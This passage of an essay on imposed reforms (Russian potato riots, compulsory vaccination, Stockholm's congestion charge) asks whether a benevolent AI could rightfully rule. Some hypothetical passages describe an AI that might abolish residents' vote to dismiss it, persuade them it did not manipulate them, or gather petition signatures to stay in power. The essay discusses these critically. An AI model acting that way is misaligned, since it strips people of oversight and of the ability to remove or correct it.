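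The plans fail because they leave out practical knowledge that nobody has written down. A Tanzanian farmer might know which corner of her land stays damp in a dry year, and which crops to mix so that something survives if the rains come late. Scott calls such knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for practical cunning. Officials placed many villages along roads, which was convenient for lorries and inspectors but not always good for crops. Moving people also made their knowledge less useful, since knowing one hillside well is little help on another. The mistakes lasted because farmers were forced to stay. If they had been free to leave a badly sited village, they would have done so, and the planners would have learned that something was wrong.

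Lal has three objections to this account. It treats state-led development as the same everywhere, so it overlooks what Tanzanians thought they were doing. It reduces African programmes to poor copies of Western ones. And it treats the state as a single actor, although officials disagreed and villagers' experiences varied. The programme's slogan, self-reliance, could mean either managing without government help or having a claim on the services of a modern state. The third objection is the most relevant to whether a wiser ruler would have done better, because if local officials were improvising, a better plan from the capital might have made no difference.

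Scott's account is also hard to test. He chose schemes that failed, and plenty of standardised schemes, such as piped water, have worked. In Tanzania, the planners lacked local knowledge and also used force. Farmers who resent a communal plot will dig it badly, so it will yield little even on well-chosen soil. A poor harvest therefore fits both Scott's theory and the simpler one that people work badly under compulsion.

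### Potatoes and forged consent

The Russian government had good reason to promote potatoes. Grain harvests failed somewhere in the empire almost every year, and potatoes grow well in much of European Russia. In 1840, after poor harvests, Nicholas I ordered state peasants, who lived on state land and were not serfs, to plant them. In *The spread of the potato blight in the Russian Empire*, Seppel attributes the campaign to Pavel Kiselev, the minister in charge of state lands. The amount planted across the empire rose from about 130,000 tonnes in 1840 to almost 800,000 in 1844.

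A similar order on the imperial family's estates had already caused riots in 1834. This time over 500,000 peasants took part, according to Russian Life (2000). They dug up potato fields, beat officials and attacked the troops sent against them. In August 1841 Nicholas ordered that disobedient peasants who were fit to serve be conscripted and the rest put to forced labour.

According to the journalist Tashevsky (2026), in *No time to explain. Just plant potatoes!*, village assemblies had to approve the use of common land for potatoes, and they often refused. Clerks under pressure to show results forged the assemblies' approval, and the peasants found out. Tashevsky calls the textbook story, in which superstitious peasants rejected the potato as the "devil's apple", almost entirely fictitious.

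Historians of the riots east of the Urals also treat the potato as a side issue. Menshchikov and Pavlutskikh (2021), in *Картофельные бунты в Зауралье как отражение традиционного сознания русского крестьянства*, trace the violence of 1842 and 1843 to a rumour that clerks had sold the peasants to a landlord, who wanted the potatoes for himself. Some people said his name was Ministerov, apparently a garbled form of "minister". Crowds demanded to see the deed of sale, which did not exist, and dragged clerks and priests through freezing rivers to make them produce it.

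The rumour was wrong, but the peasants had reasons to believe it. One district had lost up to 60% of its land in a new survey. Village officials had begun to wear braided uniforms and draw salaries that the villages had to pay but had never agreed to. Local authorities had also increased the area that each district had to plant with potatoes. Nobody did much to explain why. Seppel reports that in the Baltic provinces the official booklet on potatoes came out in German, the landlords' language, and cost 15 kopecks.

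The authorities were fairly lenient in 1842, when they pardoned all but 20 of about 700 people sentenced. In 1843 they sent artillery. About 70 people died and military courts convicted more than 400, according to Menshchikov and Pavlutskikh. Tashevsky writes that the government then gave up compulsory sowing on common land, so the rebels partly won. Seppel instead describes a campaign that continued until potato blight reached Russia in 1846.

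The blight also showed that the plan was riskier than the government had believed. The booklet had presented potatoes as a crop that hardly ever failed, but a farming society in Livland, in what is now Latvia and Estonia, warned in 1841 that seed potatoes needed a dry, frost-free cellar, which few peasants had. In 1847 blight cut Livland's potato harvest to 46% of its recent average. Kiselev wanted every family to grow enough potatoes to supply half its food if the grain failed. A Livland family that depended on potatoes to that extent would have lost more than a quarter of its food. Russia avoided a famine like Ireland's because few people relied on potatoes yet, so the peasants' reluctance may have protected them, though they could not have known it would.

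### Half a century of fines in England

Smallpox vaccination is a better test because the benefit was large and lasting. From 1853, parents in England had to have their infants vaccinated or pay a fine. After 1867, courts could fine them repeatedly over the same child, and parents who could not pay might go to prison.

The smallpox vaccine worked, but the way officials delivered it had faults, which Nadja Durbach describes in *Bodily Matters* (2005), a history of the English movement against vaccination. Poorer families had to use public vaccinators, who cut a baby's arm in several places and, a week later, took fluid from the blisters to vaccinate other babies, which could spread other infections. Protection also faded with age, and the law did not require a second dose. Doubters could point to the epidemic of 1871 and 1872, which killed more than 40,000 people in England and Wales nearly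 twenty years after vaccination became compulsory.

Leicester became the centre of resistance. *Anti-vaccination movements in the world and in Brazil* quotes a local newspaper's account of a young mother and two men who chose prison over vaccinating their children. A crowd escorted them to the police cells behind a banner and cheered them as they went in. A demonstration in the town in March 1885 drew 100,000 people, by some estimates.

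The resisters also had political power, unlike those in Russia. Local voters elected the boards of guardians that enforced the law, and in Leicester they elected opponents of it. By the late 1880s the law was not being enforced in about 120 towns and districts, according to *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, an admiring biography of a leading campaigner. The government appointed a royal commission, which sat for seven years. It concluded in 1896 that vaccination did protect people, but recommended ending repeated penalties.

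Parliament followed that advice in 1898 and added a conscience clause. Parents could avoid the fine if they convinced a magistrate that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child. From 1907 they only had to sign a declaration before an official, which would cost about a shilling, according to *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907). The medical journal that printed the article thought the change effectively ended compulsion. Smallpox nevertheless did not return to England on its old scale.

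Leicester may help to explain why compulsory vaccination of every infant turned out to be less necessary than doctors had thought. The town isolated smallpox patients in hospital and quarantined the people around them. In 1894 a hostile doctor, Glover, pointed out in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* that this system also depended on vaccination. The medical officer, the nurses and the rest of the patient's household had all been revaccinated, forming a protective ring around each case. He thought this exposed the town's hypocrisy. But by refusing compulsory infant vaccination, which was also a good plan, Leicester had helped to develop a method similar to ring vaccination, which the World Health Organization later used to help eradicate smallpox.

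### A week of fighting in Rio

Brazil's government was in more of a hurry. In 1904 President Rodrigues Alves was rebuilding Rio de Janeiro and ridding it of disease. Workmen were demolishing crowded tenements in the centre, and health teams were entering homes to kill the mosquitoes that spread yellow fever. Their director, the young scientist Oswaldo Cruz, was right about the mosquitoes, and yellow fever had almost vanished from the city by 1907. But some senior doctors opposed him in public, so an ordinary resident could hardly have known which expert to believe. *Oswaldo Gonçalves Cruz* describes one doctor who insisted that the way to fight yellow fever was to keep the soil clean.

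Congress made smallpox vaccination compulsory on 31 October. On 9 November a newspaper printed Cruz's draft rules, under which people would need a vaccination certificate to get a job, attend school or marry. Fighting broke out the next day. Crowds overturned trams and built barricades, and on 14 November cadets from the military academy marched against the president. The usual count is 30 dead, 110 injured and 945 arrested, with 461 of those arrested deported to the remote Amazon territory of Acre.

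Cruz offered to resign, but the president refused and told him that the government wanted his measures. The government still suspended compulsory vaccination. Smallpox killed thousands of people in Rio in 1908. In Salvador, another Brazilian city, a 1919 epidemic infected 4,612 people and killed 2,804 of them, according to *God for us!*, which points to vaccine shortages as well as resistance to the vaccine.

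Historians disagree about what the crowds in Rio were fighting for. Nicolau Sevcenko, in *A Revolta da Vacina* (1984), stresses the demolitions, which had driven poor people out of the city centre. José Murilo de Carvalho, in *Os Bestializados* (1987), gives more weight to moral outrage at the idea of government agents entering homes and handling the bodies of wives and daughters. The cadets' leaders used the crisis to try to overthrow the government. People could have revolted for any of these reasons without thinking that vaccination was useless.

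### Were people refusing the benefit or the force?

English parents left the best record of their reasons, but the law distorted it. Parents could get an exemption only by claiming to believe that vaccination would harm their child, so the roughly 200,000 exemptions that magistrates issued in the first months of the conscience clause are not a reliable measure of disbelief in vaccination. A father who thought the vaccine was safe but objected to the state forcing it on his daughter had to pretend to doubt it or pay the fine.

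Hundreds of thousands of people in Glasgow accepted a second smallpox vaccination without being forced, once they could see the danger for themselves. *Progress in State Medicine* (1903) reports that only 8,001 people over the age of ten were revaccinated there in 1900, although the city had over 400 cases of smallpox. The disease then spread rapidly, and the paper puts the number revaccinated in 1901 at over 400,000, in a city of about three quarters of a million. Reportedly, none of them caught smallpox, while 2,255 people who had refused revaccination did so between April 1900 and May 1902. This comparison may somewhat overstate the vaccine's effect, since those who refused may have been poorer and lived in more crowded conditions.

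Disbelief could also be reasonable. In the 1850s, vaccine sent from London to the Brazilian province of Paraná often spoiled on the way and failed to protect the people who received it. *Smallpox vaccination in the Brazilian province of Paraná, 1853-1863* notes that this fed popular distrust of doctors' advice, while many officials blamed popular resistance and called for more coercion. Forcing more people to be vaccinated would not have protected them when the vaccine had spoiled.

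The fines added a grievance because wealthy parents could pay them repeatedly, while poor parents lost furniture or went to prison. A dispute about medicine became one about class. *A vaccination romance*, a study of an 1898 novel written to persuade working-class doubters, also describes resentment of a state that claimed control over people's bodies. Exempting objectors from the fines dealt with both complaints. But the 1898 law also replaced fluid from babies' arms with a safer vaccine from calves, so we cannot tell how much of the later calm came from less force and how much from the safer vaccine.

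In Russia, distrust of the state explains the resistance better than doubt about the potato's value. Alexander Herzen, a writer once exiled to one of the affected provinces, recalled that many state villages grew potatoes before anyone ordered them to. Seppel disagrees, arguing that the peasantry did not adopt the potato as a food crop voluntarily. Both could be right if families grew a few potatoes in their gardens but lived on grain. Either way, a peasant who believed that planting potatoes would make him a serf was resisting serfdom rather than a famine reserve. If he had been right about the deed of sale, most people today would think his resistance justified.

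None of these cases clearly shows people refusing a benefit they believed in just because someone imposed it. The German surveys on COVID-19 are better evidence of that, since many respondents would accept a vaccine but not a mandate. The historical cases show that force usually comes with other grievances, such as fines, hated officials and past wrongs, and that people respond to all of them at once.

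A ruler can also win people over by trickery. Tashevsky retells the story that Antoine-Augustin Parmentier promoted potatoes in eighteenth-century France by having soldiers guard a field of them by day and leave it unguarded at night, so that local people would think the crop valuable and steal it. The story may be embellished, but if it is true, the French adopted potatoes without riots. They still had no more say than the Russians in whether anyone should change their diet.

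### The villages that did not riot

Historians know about these five reforms largely because people resisted them. Courts, soldiers and newspapers record riots, but people rarely write about a village that plants its potatoes peacefully. Suppose rulers impose 100 good reforms and people riot against five. If historians write about those five and two of the peaceful ones, five of the seven known cases will involve riots. A reader might conclude that people usually rebel against good reforms, even though they rebelled against only 5% of them.

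Even these examples include signs of the missing cases, in which people accepted an imposed reform. Potato planting in Russia rose sixfold during the years of the riots, so a great many villages must have complied. *Progress in State Medicine* mentions that vaccination met much less opposition in Scotland than in England, though far fewer people have heard of Scottish vaccination than of the opposition in Leicester. It also mentions that Germany had required a second dose for schoolchildren since 1874.

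Silence is poor evidence of acceptance, however. Tanzanian farmers who neglected a communal plot left fewer traces than an open revolt would have. Written consent can also mislead. A historian who had only the minutes of the Russian village assemblies would count the forged approvals as genuine. And a good reform that rulers drop because they expect trouble may never enter the record.

Counting unrest systematically avoids some of these problems. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen collected data on peasant disturbances across nineteenth-century Russia and used the timing of different reforms to estimate their effects. When Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, partly to prevent unrest, disturbances among them rose sharply. The researchers attribute the rise to the terms of the reform, which landowners had bent in their own favour, and to the hope that protest would win something better. People can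 therefore riot after a reform because they want more of it, and a historian who only counted riots might mistake this for opposition.

### If the ruler had known more

Some of these failures came from ignorance that a capable AI would not share. With good soil and rainfall records, it would not have put a village where nothing grows. It would have known that seed potatoes need cellars and that protection against smallpox fades. It might still have missed the blight, which was new to Europe in the 1840s. It could learn much of what Scott's farmers knew by asking them, if they were still farming and trusted it enough to answer honestly.

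An AI might carry out its own decisions without clerks, and then nobody would have to forge a village's consent to please a superior. But if it worked through officials whose careers depended on meeting its targets, they would have the same reason to lie as the Russian clerks did.

A ruler can understand his subjects well and still come into conflict with them. Joseph's nobles would have lost their privileges however well he understood them, and the families who wanted proper coffins cared about something he did not value. A ruler's knowledge also doesn't help people who can't check it. The peasants near the Urals could not know what the minister was thinking, so they judged his order by the officials they knew. People would probably judge a new AI by the governments and companies they already knew, and the further its reasoning went beyond their own, the harder it would be to tell good advice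 from a trick.

A ruler who knows that force backfires may still use it. Kiselev wrote in 1847, after the riots, that improvements in farming never last when imposed by force. Nyerere had said much the same, but he later ordered millions of people to move because persuasion was slow and he thought the need was urgent. An AI that could calculate how many children would die of smallpox during each year of persuasion would face the same pressure to use force, and would have a stronger argument for it.

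If the AI did use force, it would also be much better at it. Leicester could try isolation only because its guardians could defy the government for years. If an AI worked every valve in the drought town, the residents of a street could not ration water in their own way, so the town would discover a better method only if the AI thought of trying it.

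## When imposed changes come to be accepted

Resistance to an imposed change often fades. In a 1955 advisory referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament approved a switch to the right anyway in 1963, under pressure from the Council of Europe and the Nordic Council. The country changed sides on 3 September 1967, and no serious campaign to change back followed.

The government had good reasons for the switch. All of Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and over 90% of Swedish drivers had cars built for it, which made overtaking on narrow roads dangerous. But the switch is weak evidence that voters came to support the change. Once everyone else drives on the right, opponents have to do the same for their own safety, so their compliance doesn't show that they changed their minds. They could also still think the switch was a mistake but not want to pay to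 reverse it.

### A charge that drivers came to support

Stockholm's congestion charge is better evidence, because drivers could pay it and still tell pollsters they hated it. They paid €1 to €2 each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. Eliasson (2014) recounts in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* that the small Green party forced through a trial in exchange for supporting the national government, even though the city's mayor had promised not to introduce charges.

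Attitudes worsened between the decision and the start of the trial, and by one estimate two thirds of the public were against the charge. In a poll just before the trial began in January 2006, 43% of the city's voters were in favour. Congestion then fell sharply, and support reached 54% in the last poll of the trial, according to Access Magazine (2016). The trial ended in July, and in September about 53% of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. Corporate Knights reports that support had risen to 66% in a 2007 poll.

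People may have learned that the charge worked. But positive articles also replaced neutral ones in the press during the trial, so some people may have been responding to the coverage rather than to emptier roads.

Other cities had mixed results. T&E's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*, from a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, reports that opposition in London largely disappeared once its charge took effect, while Edinburgh's voters clearly rejected a charge they had never tried. But experiencing a charge does not guarantee support for it. Gothenburg introduced one in 2013, and a majority voted against it in an advisory referendum the next year, though the city kept it. A review of British walking and cycling schemes, *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions*, found that support rose after some schemes began, but not in every social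 group, and that few studies had collected much data after the schemes started.

Many smokers have come to support smoking bans after living under them. Fong and colleagues (2006) interviewed Irish smokers shortly before Ireland banned smoking in workplaces in 2004, and again about a year later. Support for a total ban rose from 43% to 67% in workplaces in general, from 45% to 77% in restaurants and from 13% to 46% in bars.

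Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, found the same pattern in survey data from 49,674 people. According to Becker (2025), the surveys covered European smoking bans, American seatbelt laws and lower Dutch speed limits. Granulo and colleagues also ran six experiments with 4,629 participants, telling some that a measure, such as a tax on meat, was about to start and others that it had been in force for a year. The second group showed less reactance, although only the description differed.

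Granulo and his colleagues explain this as a shift in attention, from what people will personally lose before a change towards what society gains after it. Participants may also have sensibly inferred that a measure that has lasted a year probably hasn't been a disaster.

### Resisting only what might be stopped

People may also talk themselves into liking what they cannot escape, which psychologists call rationalisation and which works against reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that people rationalise a restriction when it is certain and resist it when it might still fail.

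In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would. The students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

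Students who thought the law was certain viewed it more favourably than the first group did, and those who thought it was only likely viewed it less favourably than the first group. If the descriptions had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance about 4% and 6% of the time, respectively. The pattern was stronger among students who drove often and absent among those who rarely drove.

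To test whether a law that is certain to pass simply seems like a better law, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, and told half of them that the ban was planned for India. People told that the ban was certain in their own country considered phone use less important than those who read about the same ban in India. People told that the American ban might still fail considered phone use more important. This resistance was similar whether the ban had a very small or a reasonable chance of failing.

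These experiments were small, with about 25 to 30 people in each group, and measured opinions only minutes after people read about a law. Laurin and her colleagues also expect the effect to have limits, and doubt that Americans would rationalise a sudden announcement that the state would arrange all marriages.

Later research supports parts of the theory. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) tested the idea that people rationalise a change more once it takes effect because it then feels more real. San Franciscans viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it began than just before. The samples were small, however, with 29 people before and 50 different people after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

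The other two studies followed the same people over time. Laurin asked 248 smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would ban it. Those she asked again after the ban began remembered smoking there less than they had first reported, while those she asked again just before it began gave much the same answer as before. She also surveyed 621 Americans before and just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. They were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. Even people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration tended to become slightly more positive about him. His presidency was only a few days old, so they could hardly have been responding to its results.

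In *Bounded rationalization*, Munz and Greenberg report seven experiments with 2,557 participants. People rationalised outcomes that others had assigned to them as well as those they had chosen, and did so more when they had come to accept the outcome. The researchers suggest that finality and consent to the process may both encourage this. An indirect test in *Turning Restriction Into Change* was less supportive. Among about 110 participants, neither a strictly compulsory environmental scheme nor a less absolute one significantly increased reactance compared with a voluntary version.

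### An AI that nobody can remove

This research suggests that people might resent a benevolent AI government less if they could not remove it. In the phone experiment, even a very small chance of escape provoked resistance, and residents of the drought town always have a possible way out if they can dismiss the AI by majority vote. If they could never dismiss it, they would have more reason to persuade themselves that it is good. An AI that aimed only at acceptance would therefore have a motive to abolish the vote.

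This seems to conflict with the British experiments on investing and dating, in which people were less accepting of decisions they could not refuse. But those participants, like the Americans who read about India, were judging imaginary arrangements that would never bind them. Both results could hold for an AI government if people object to an AI they cannot dismiss when a pollster describes it, but come to accept it once they live under it.

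The Stockholm trial is some evidence against the prediction. Opinion of the charge improved during the trial, even though a vote on it was still to come. People might therefore accept rule by an AI that visibly delivers good results, even if that rule isn't permanent. The rise in opposition before the trial fits the theory better, since people could still hope to stop the charge then and had not seen it work.

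People who accept a regime because it seems permanent could also suddenly stop accepting it. Laurin and her colleagues suggested that the Arab uprisings of 2011 spread partly because people saw similar regimes fall and realised that their own might too. If a neighbouring town managed to shut down its AI, residents who had seemed content for years might begin to resent theirs, even if the water supply hadn't changed.

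### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference*, a want that has changed to fit what is available. People do not choose to adapt in this way, and usually don't notice it happening. Adapting spares them the frustration of wanting what they cannot have.

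Elster distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose a woman has to move to the countryside and comes to prefer it. If she prefers it because she has learned what country life is like, she should still prefer it when she is free to return to the city. If she changes her mind as soon as she can return, her preference was probably an adaptation.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen worried that adaptation can hide severe deprivation. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discussed a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen concluded that people's contentment is a poor measure of how well their lives go. An AI that measured welfare by satisfied preferences could do well on that measure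 by leading residents to want less.

However, people's opinions before a change have also adapted to their circumstances. Stockholm's drivers were used to toll-free roads, which may explain much of their early opposition, just as attachment to the familiar may explain some of the hostility to AI in polls. Adaptation is also not always a mistake, as when someone who loses the use of her legs comes to love wheelchair basketball. We therefore cannot dismiss later acceptance just because circumstances shaped it, and have to ask what brought it about.

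### When acceptance does not count

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a narrower test in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He argued that a state owes a justification to the people it coerces, because the power to coerce them does not by itself make coercion right. Their acceptance of that justification normally counts in the state's favour. But under his *critical theory principle*, their acceptance doesn't count if the state produced it through the same coercive power that needs justifying.

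A cult leader who cuts his followers off from everyone else until they believe in his authority cannot cite their belief as evidence that he has any. The principle rules out only that justification, so he might still have authority for some other reason.

But every government helps to produce its own support. Democracies, for example, teach children to value democracy. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would keep a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. A pupil who learns that the government wrote her civics course can read its critics and may still value democracy. A cult member who learned how the leader had manipulated him would probably lose his faith.

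Stockholm's charge passes this test fairly well. The government used its power to impose the trial, and some drivers may have rationalised a charge they had to pay. But residents could see whether the roads were emptier, hear from opponents and compare life with and without the charge. It had been off for seven weeks when they voted, and Stockholm's voters supported it knowing that politicians had forced it through.

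We can learn less from their vote about the commuters who lived outside the city. About half of the neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, and most of the votes cast across the county were against the charge. In Gothenburg, the city kept the charge after losing the vote. Any later rise in support there would be weaker evidence in favour of the charge, because people had already tried to refuse it and failed.

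Now suppose that an AI the residents cannot dismiss runs the drought town's water and also answers their questions about it. After ten years, 90% of them approve. Some approve because they have seen that the taps keep running, some because they are stuck with the AI, and some because it persuaded them. The first reason is a response to evidence, but the AI's power produced the other two. A poll cannot distinguish these reasons, and residents may not know which applies to them.

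Williams's question is also harder to answer in this town. If residents wonder whether the AI manipulated them, they may have to ask the AI, and it could persuade them that it did not. They can't remove it for seven weeks to see whether they change their minds, because we have assumed that it can't be dismissed. An AI that can't be dismissed may therefore gain acceptance more easily than one that can, but that acceptance would be much weaker evidence that it has a right to rule.

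### How far AI can move opinion

AI's ability to persuade makes this problem more serious. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average, the models moved them 9.4 points towards the position the models were assigned to argue for, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

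Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive, since telling one model to invent information did not significantly increase its effect. An AI might therefore persuade people with accurate facts it selected for that purpose.

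*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had time to research them and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
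| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

*Shift towards the persuader's position, compared with people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026).*

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Whether participants thought the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate.

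AI can also influence what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. If an AI asked residents to sign a petition to keep it in power, their signatures might therefore be weak evidence of what they believed.

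Most of the change in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the debating and canvassing experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to one model remained after a month. One conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to change many people's politics permanently, and most people might not listen for nine minutes outside a paid study.

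But a governing AI would have many chances to repeat its arguments, because residents would talk to it whenever they asked or complained about their ration, perhaps for the rest of their lives. These experiments did not test contact on that scale, or whether an AI can persuade people to accept its own rule, which they might resist more strongly than an argument about tax or housing. In an ordinary campaign, rival persuaders can partly cancel each other out, but a town with a single AI might have no other persuader able to match it.

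Residents' consent would still depend on the AI even if it were forbidden to discuss its own performance. To decide whether to keep the AI, they need to know how much water is left and what another plan would have done, and the AI may be their only source for this. Unlike drivers in Stockholm, who could look at the roads, the residents would need engineers or a second AI with access to the same data and no stake in the answer. They would also have to be able to act on what they learned.

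## Whether good results can give a right to rule

If an AI had produced its subjects' approval, it could not cite that approval as proof of its right to rule. It might still have that right if good results are enough to confer it. Several philosophers have argued that they could be, at least on some matters.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz set out the best-known of these accounts, the *service conception* of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his view, an authority exists to help people do what they already have good reason to do. According to his *normal justification thesis*, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you will probably act more in line with the reasons that apply to you if you follow their directives than if you rely on your own judgement.

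A grower in the drought town has good reason to leave enough water for the hospital and to keep his own trees alive. He cannot work out the right amount to use, because it depends on the rain and on how much everyone else uses. If following the AI's ration would get him closer to that amount than guessing would, the thesis supports the AI's authority over his water.

Raz thought that an authority's directive replaces the reasons behind it, much as a court's judgment stops both sides from rearguing the case. The AI considered the grower's trees when it set his ration, so he should not count them again when deciding whether to obey. If he obeyed only when his own calculation agreed, he would lose the benefit of the AI's better judgement.

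This kind of authority can vary from person to person. Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, since she knows more than the officials. If an AI ruled and knew more than everyone, nobody would be exempt for this reason.

Raz added an *independence condition*, which limits authority to matters where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. This explains why a man whose sister chose his job, flat and wife can complain even if she chose well. A town's water supply is a better candidate for authority, because no resident could settle it alone. But the condition concerns individuals, and a community might also have an interest in deciding some things for itself, such as whether to save its old orchards.

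It can be hard to tell whether the condition is met. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board, but for another member, making the decision might be an important exercise of autonomy. Placani argues that people may have no common measure for comparing the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves. Raz did not claim that his two conditions always suffice, and in *The Problem of Authority* he acknowledged that many readers had found the account implausible.

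### Votes as power over other people

Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that people have a right to political power only to the extent that giving it to them leads to the best results. He thinks nobody has a basic right to power over others, and voting is a form of that power. A resident who votes on water rations, for example, affects her neighbours' rations as well as her own. She therefore has to justify her power by its effects, just as a king would. Democracy passes this test if it governs better than the alternatives. If an AI clearly governed better than a democracy, the same argument would favour the AI.

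In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant could reasonably reject the verdict of jurors who had ignored the evidence, even if the court had selected them properly. Brennan argues that citizens have a similar complaint when an ignorant or irrational electorate makes decisions that seriously affect their lives. He favours *epistocracy*, in which political power depends partly on knowledge. For example, people who pass a test might get extra votes.

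Brennan's argument disqualifies incompetent rulers, but it does not entitle competent ones to rule, just as a surgeon's skill does not entitle her to operate on whoever needs it. If every human government were incompetent, the AI might have a claim to rule by default. But the drought town's council is not incompetent just because it governs worse than the AI.

### Four versions of the AI

Critics object to rule by the wise for different reasons, and some of these apply only if the ruler has faults. We can separate the objections by imagining an AI ruler and giving it one advantage at a time.

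- *Infallible*: it is never wrong about what will happen or which result is best, and it always aims at that result. Some philosophers deny that there is always a best result to be right about, and they would reject this assumption immediately.
- *Explainable*: it can also give its real reasons in terms that residents can follow.
- *Dismissible*: a majority can also remove it, and the council is able to take over.
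- *Consented to*: every adult resident has also freely agreed to the arrangement.

### What people lose by not governing

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill rejected the idea that a good despot would be the best possible ruler. He pictured one man of superhuman mental energy managing the affairs of a passive people. Mill thought people who have no power over public matters stop thinking about them, and that their minds and sympathies narrow.

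The despot could try to prevent this by allowing a free press and local councils, but public opinion might then turn against him. Mill argued that the despot would have to give way to it and cease to be a despot, suppress his opponents, or live in permanent conflict with them.

Mill's objection is about results, however, because people whose mental abilities have weakened have worse lives. An infallible AI would count that loss and hand back any decision where residents would gain more from the practice of deciding than from a better plan. It might let them run the parks badly for years. So the objection limits how much a good AI would decide, but it does not show that the AI has no right to decide the rest. Mill himself judged despotism by its effects, accepting it for peoples he called barbarians provided that it improved them. He also worked for the East India Company for 35 years.

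Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. He thinks one objection does apply, which is that a people, as opposed to its individual members, would have too little opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. If a country abolishes slavery after a long campaign, its people have achieved something together that they would not have achieved if an AI had abolished it for them.

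The enslaved people would surely have preferred the AI to free them sooner, and their freedom matters more than the campaigners' record. Donahue's objection is therefore strongest where people can take their time without anyone suffering for it. In those cases, an infallible AI could not fully answer the objection by handing decisions back to the residents, because they would deserve less of the credit for getting things right if it would always step in before a serious mistake.

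### Knowing best and being in charge

Robert Dahl called rule by those who know best *guardianship*. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would need to know what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and want to do so. He doubted that any group could meet these requirements. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human could have. The case against guardianship would then have to rest on something other than the rulers' lack of knowledge.

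In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*. A doctor may be correct that her patient should stop smoking, but she has no right to confiscate his cigarettes. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Stone and Mittelstadt similarly argue that research on automated decisions often confuses legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency.

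Estlund's *acceptability requirement* is that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. A mistaken view can still be qualified, but some views, such as a racist's, are too unreasonable to count. Even if the AI were the best ruler, reasonable people could doubt that it was. Explaining its decisions would reduce those doubts, but a resident could follow every step of its reasoning about the water and still reasonably deny that the AI should have the final say.

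Mulligan replies that objections like this would also rule out democracy, since reasonable people can object to any plausible way of governing. Estlund thinks majority rule needs less justification because it does not rank one citizen's judgement above another's. But in a later paper, he doubts that democracy can avoid ruling people against their will. If he is right, critics of AI rule have to explain why being overruled by fellow citizens is better than being overruled by an AI.

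Estlund's theory also allows results to create authority in some cases. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse, so Estlund thinks refusing does not free him from her authority. If people in the drought town would die without a plan that only the AI could coordinate, residents might also be wrong to refuse its orders, though the attendant's authority lasts only until the emergency ends.

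### A kind master

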